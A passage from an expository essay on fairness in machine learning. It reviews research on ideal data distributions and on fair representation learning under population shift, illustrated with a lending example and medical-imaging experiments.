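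The existence of ideal data doesn't show that they describe the real applicants. Many inaccurate rules are optimal for some imaginary population, just as approving everyone is perfectly accurate if everyone repays. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal distributions may not be unique, and suggest choosing ones close to the actual data. But a distribution close to the data can still differ from the real one, and an employer that uses a cut-off of 2 today will still accept 15.9% of unqualified applicants in group 0. The paper's main results also assume equal base rates, so they don't cover the loss that unequal base rates cause under parity.

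Their proposal to collect more data is more useful in practice. They prove that a new input makes a group easier to classify exactly when it provides information about the target that the existing inputs don't. Suppose group 0 takes a second test, on which qualified applicants average 2 and unqualified applicants average 1. If the employer still rejects 2.3% of qualified applicants, it accepts 12.3% of unqualified ones instead of 15.9%. The fair rule's error rate on the real applicants falls from 9.1% to 7.3%.

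### Hiding the group when the population changes

A model can also learn a relationship from its training data that no longer holds in the data it is later used on. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask whether fair representations can improve accuracy in that situation. They first prove that fair representations cannot improve accuracy when the training and test data come from the same population.

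A fair representation is called effective if it removes information about the group that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it keeps all the information about the target in the original data. No representation can be both if the population stays the same.

They prove this with a causal model, but there is also a more direct argument. A lender only needs to know an applicant's repayment probability, η_Y(x). If Z keeps all the information about repayment, the lender can calculate η_Y(x) from Z. If Z also reveals nothing about the group, then neither does η_Y(x). So if ordinary training learned only η_Y(x), there would be no information about the group to remove. Jones and colleagues assume that ordinary training keeps only the information needed for prediction. Real networks may keep more, and removing that extra information could be harmless.

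Losing information about the target doesn't always cause more mistakes. If 70% of type 1 and 90% of type 2 would repay, merging them hides the group and loses information, but the lender approves everyone either way. The theorem therefore rules out a gain in accuracy for an ideal lender but doesn't prove that its accuracy must fall.

Hiding the group can improve accuracy when the population changes. Suppose the lender in the example also sees each applicant's branch, which reveals their group. A fee at group 0's branch lowers the repayment rate of type 1 customers there from 90% to 40%. The lender learns from records made while the fee applies, and then the bank abolishes the fee.

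| Data the lender receives | Error rate while the fee exists | Error rate after the fee ends |
|---|---|---|
| Type and branch | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Type only | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Nothing that reveals the group | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A lender that knows the branch learns to refuse type 1 applicants from group 0, and keeps refusing them after the fee ends. Removing the branch prevents this mistake. But the type also helps predict the group, so a fully fair representation would remove the type too. The lender would then refuse everyone, because only 45% of people repaid while the fee existed.

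Jones and colleagues tested fair representations on five sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. They divided patients into groups in different ways, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and grouping. They trained networks to detect disease, both in the ordinary way and against an adversary that tries to infer the patient's group. When the training and test data came from the same population, the adversary reduced or barely changed accuracy for both groups in every combination.

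They then biased the training data for one group by either corrupting its images, changing some of its diagnoses, or removing some of its patients so that its disease rate differed from the other group's. They tested the networks on unaltered images.

Adversarial training improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group when its images were corrupted and the group was easy to identify from an image. It helped little with the other two biases. This is relevant to Cofone's argument because changing one group's diagnoses is a form of biased labelling, and hiding the group did not reliably help the networks recover the correct diagnoses.

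The results also depended strongly on how easily a network could identify the group. Across the three biases, adversarial training tended to help the disadvantaged group without harming the other when the group was easy to identify, and to make predictions much less accurate for both groups when it was hard to identify. Jones and colleagues suggest that, in the harder cases, the features that reveal the group may overlap with those that reveal the disease, much as the type reveals both group and repayment in the example population.

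These experiments treat the original images as unbiased, although they may contain biases. The biases the researchers added are also probably simpler than real ones. A more realistic test would need a biased dataset for training and an unbiased one for testing. Jones and colleagues point out that such data are hard to find, and that anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it directly.
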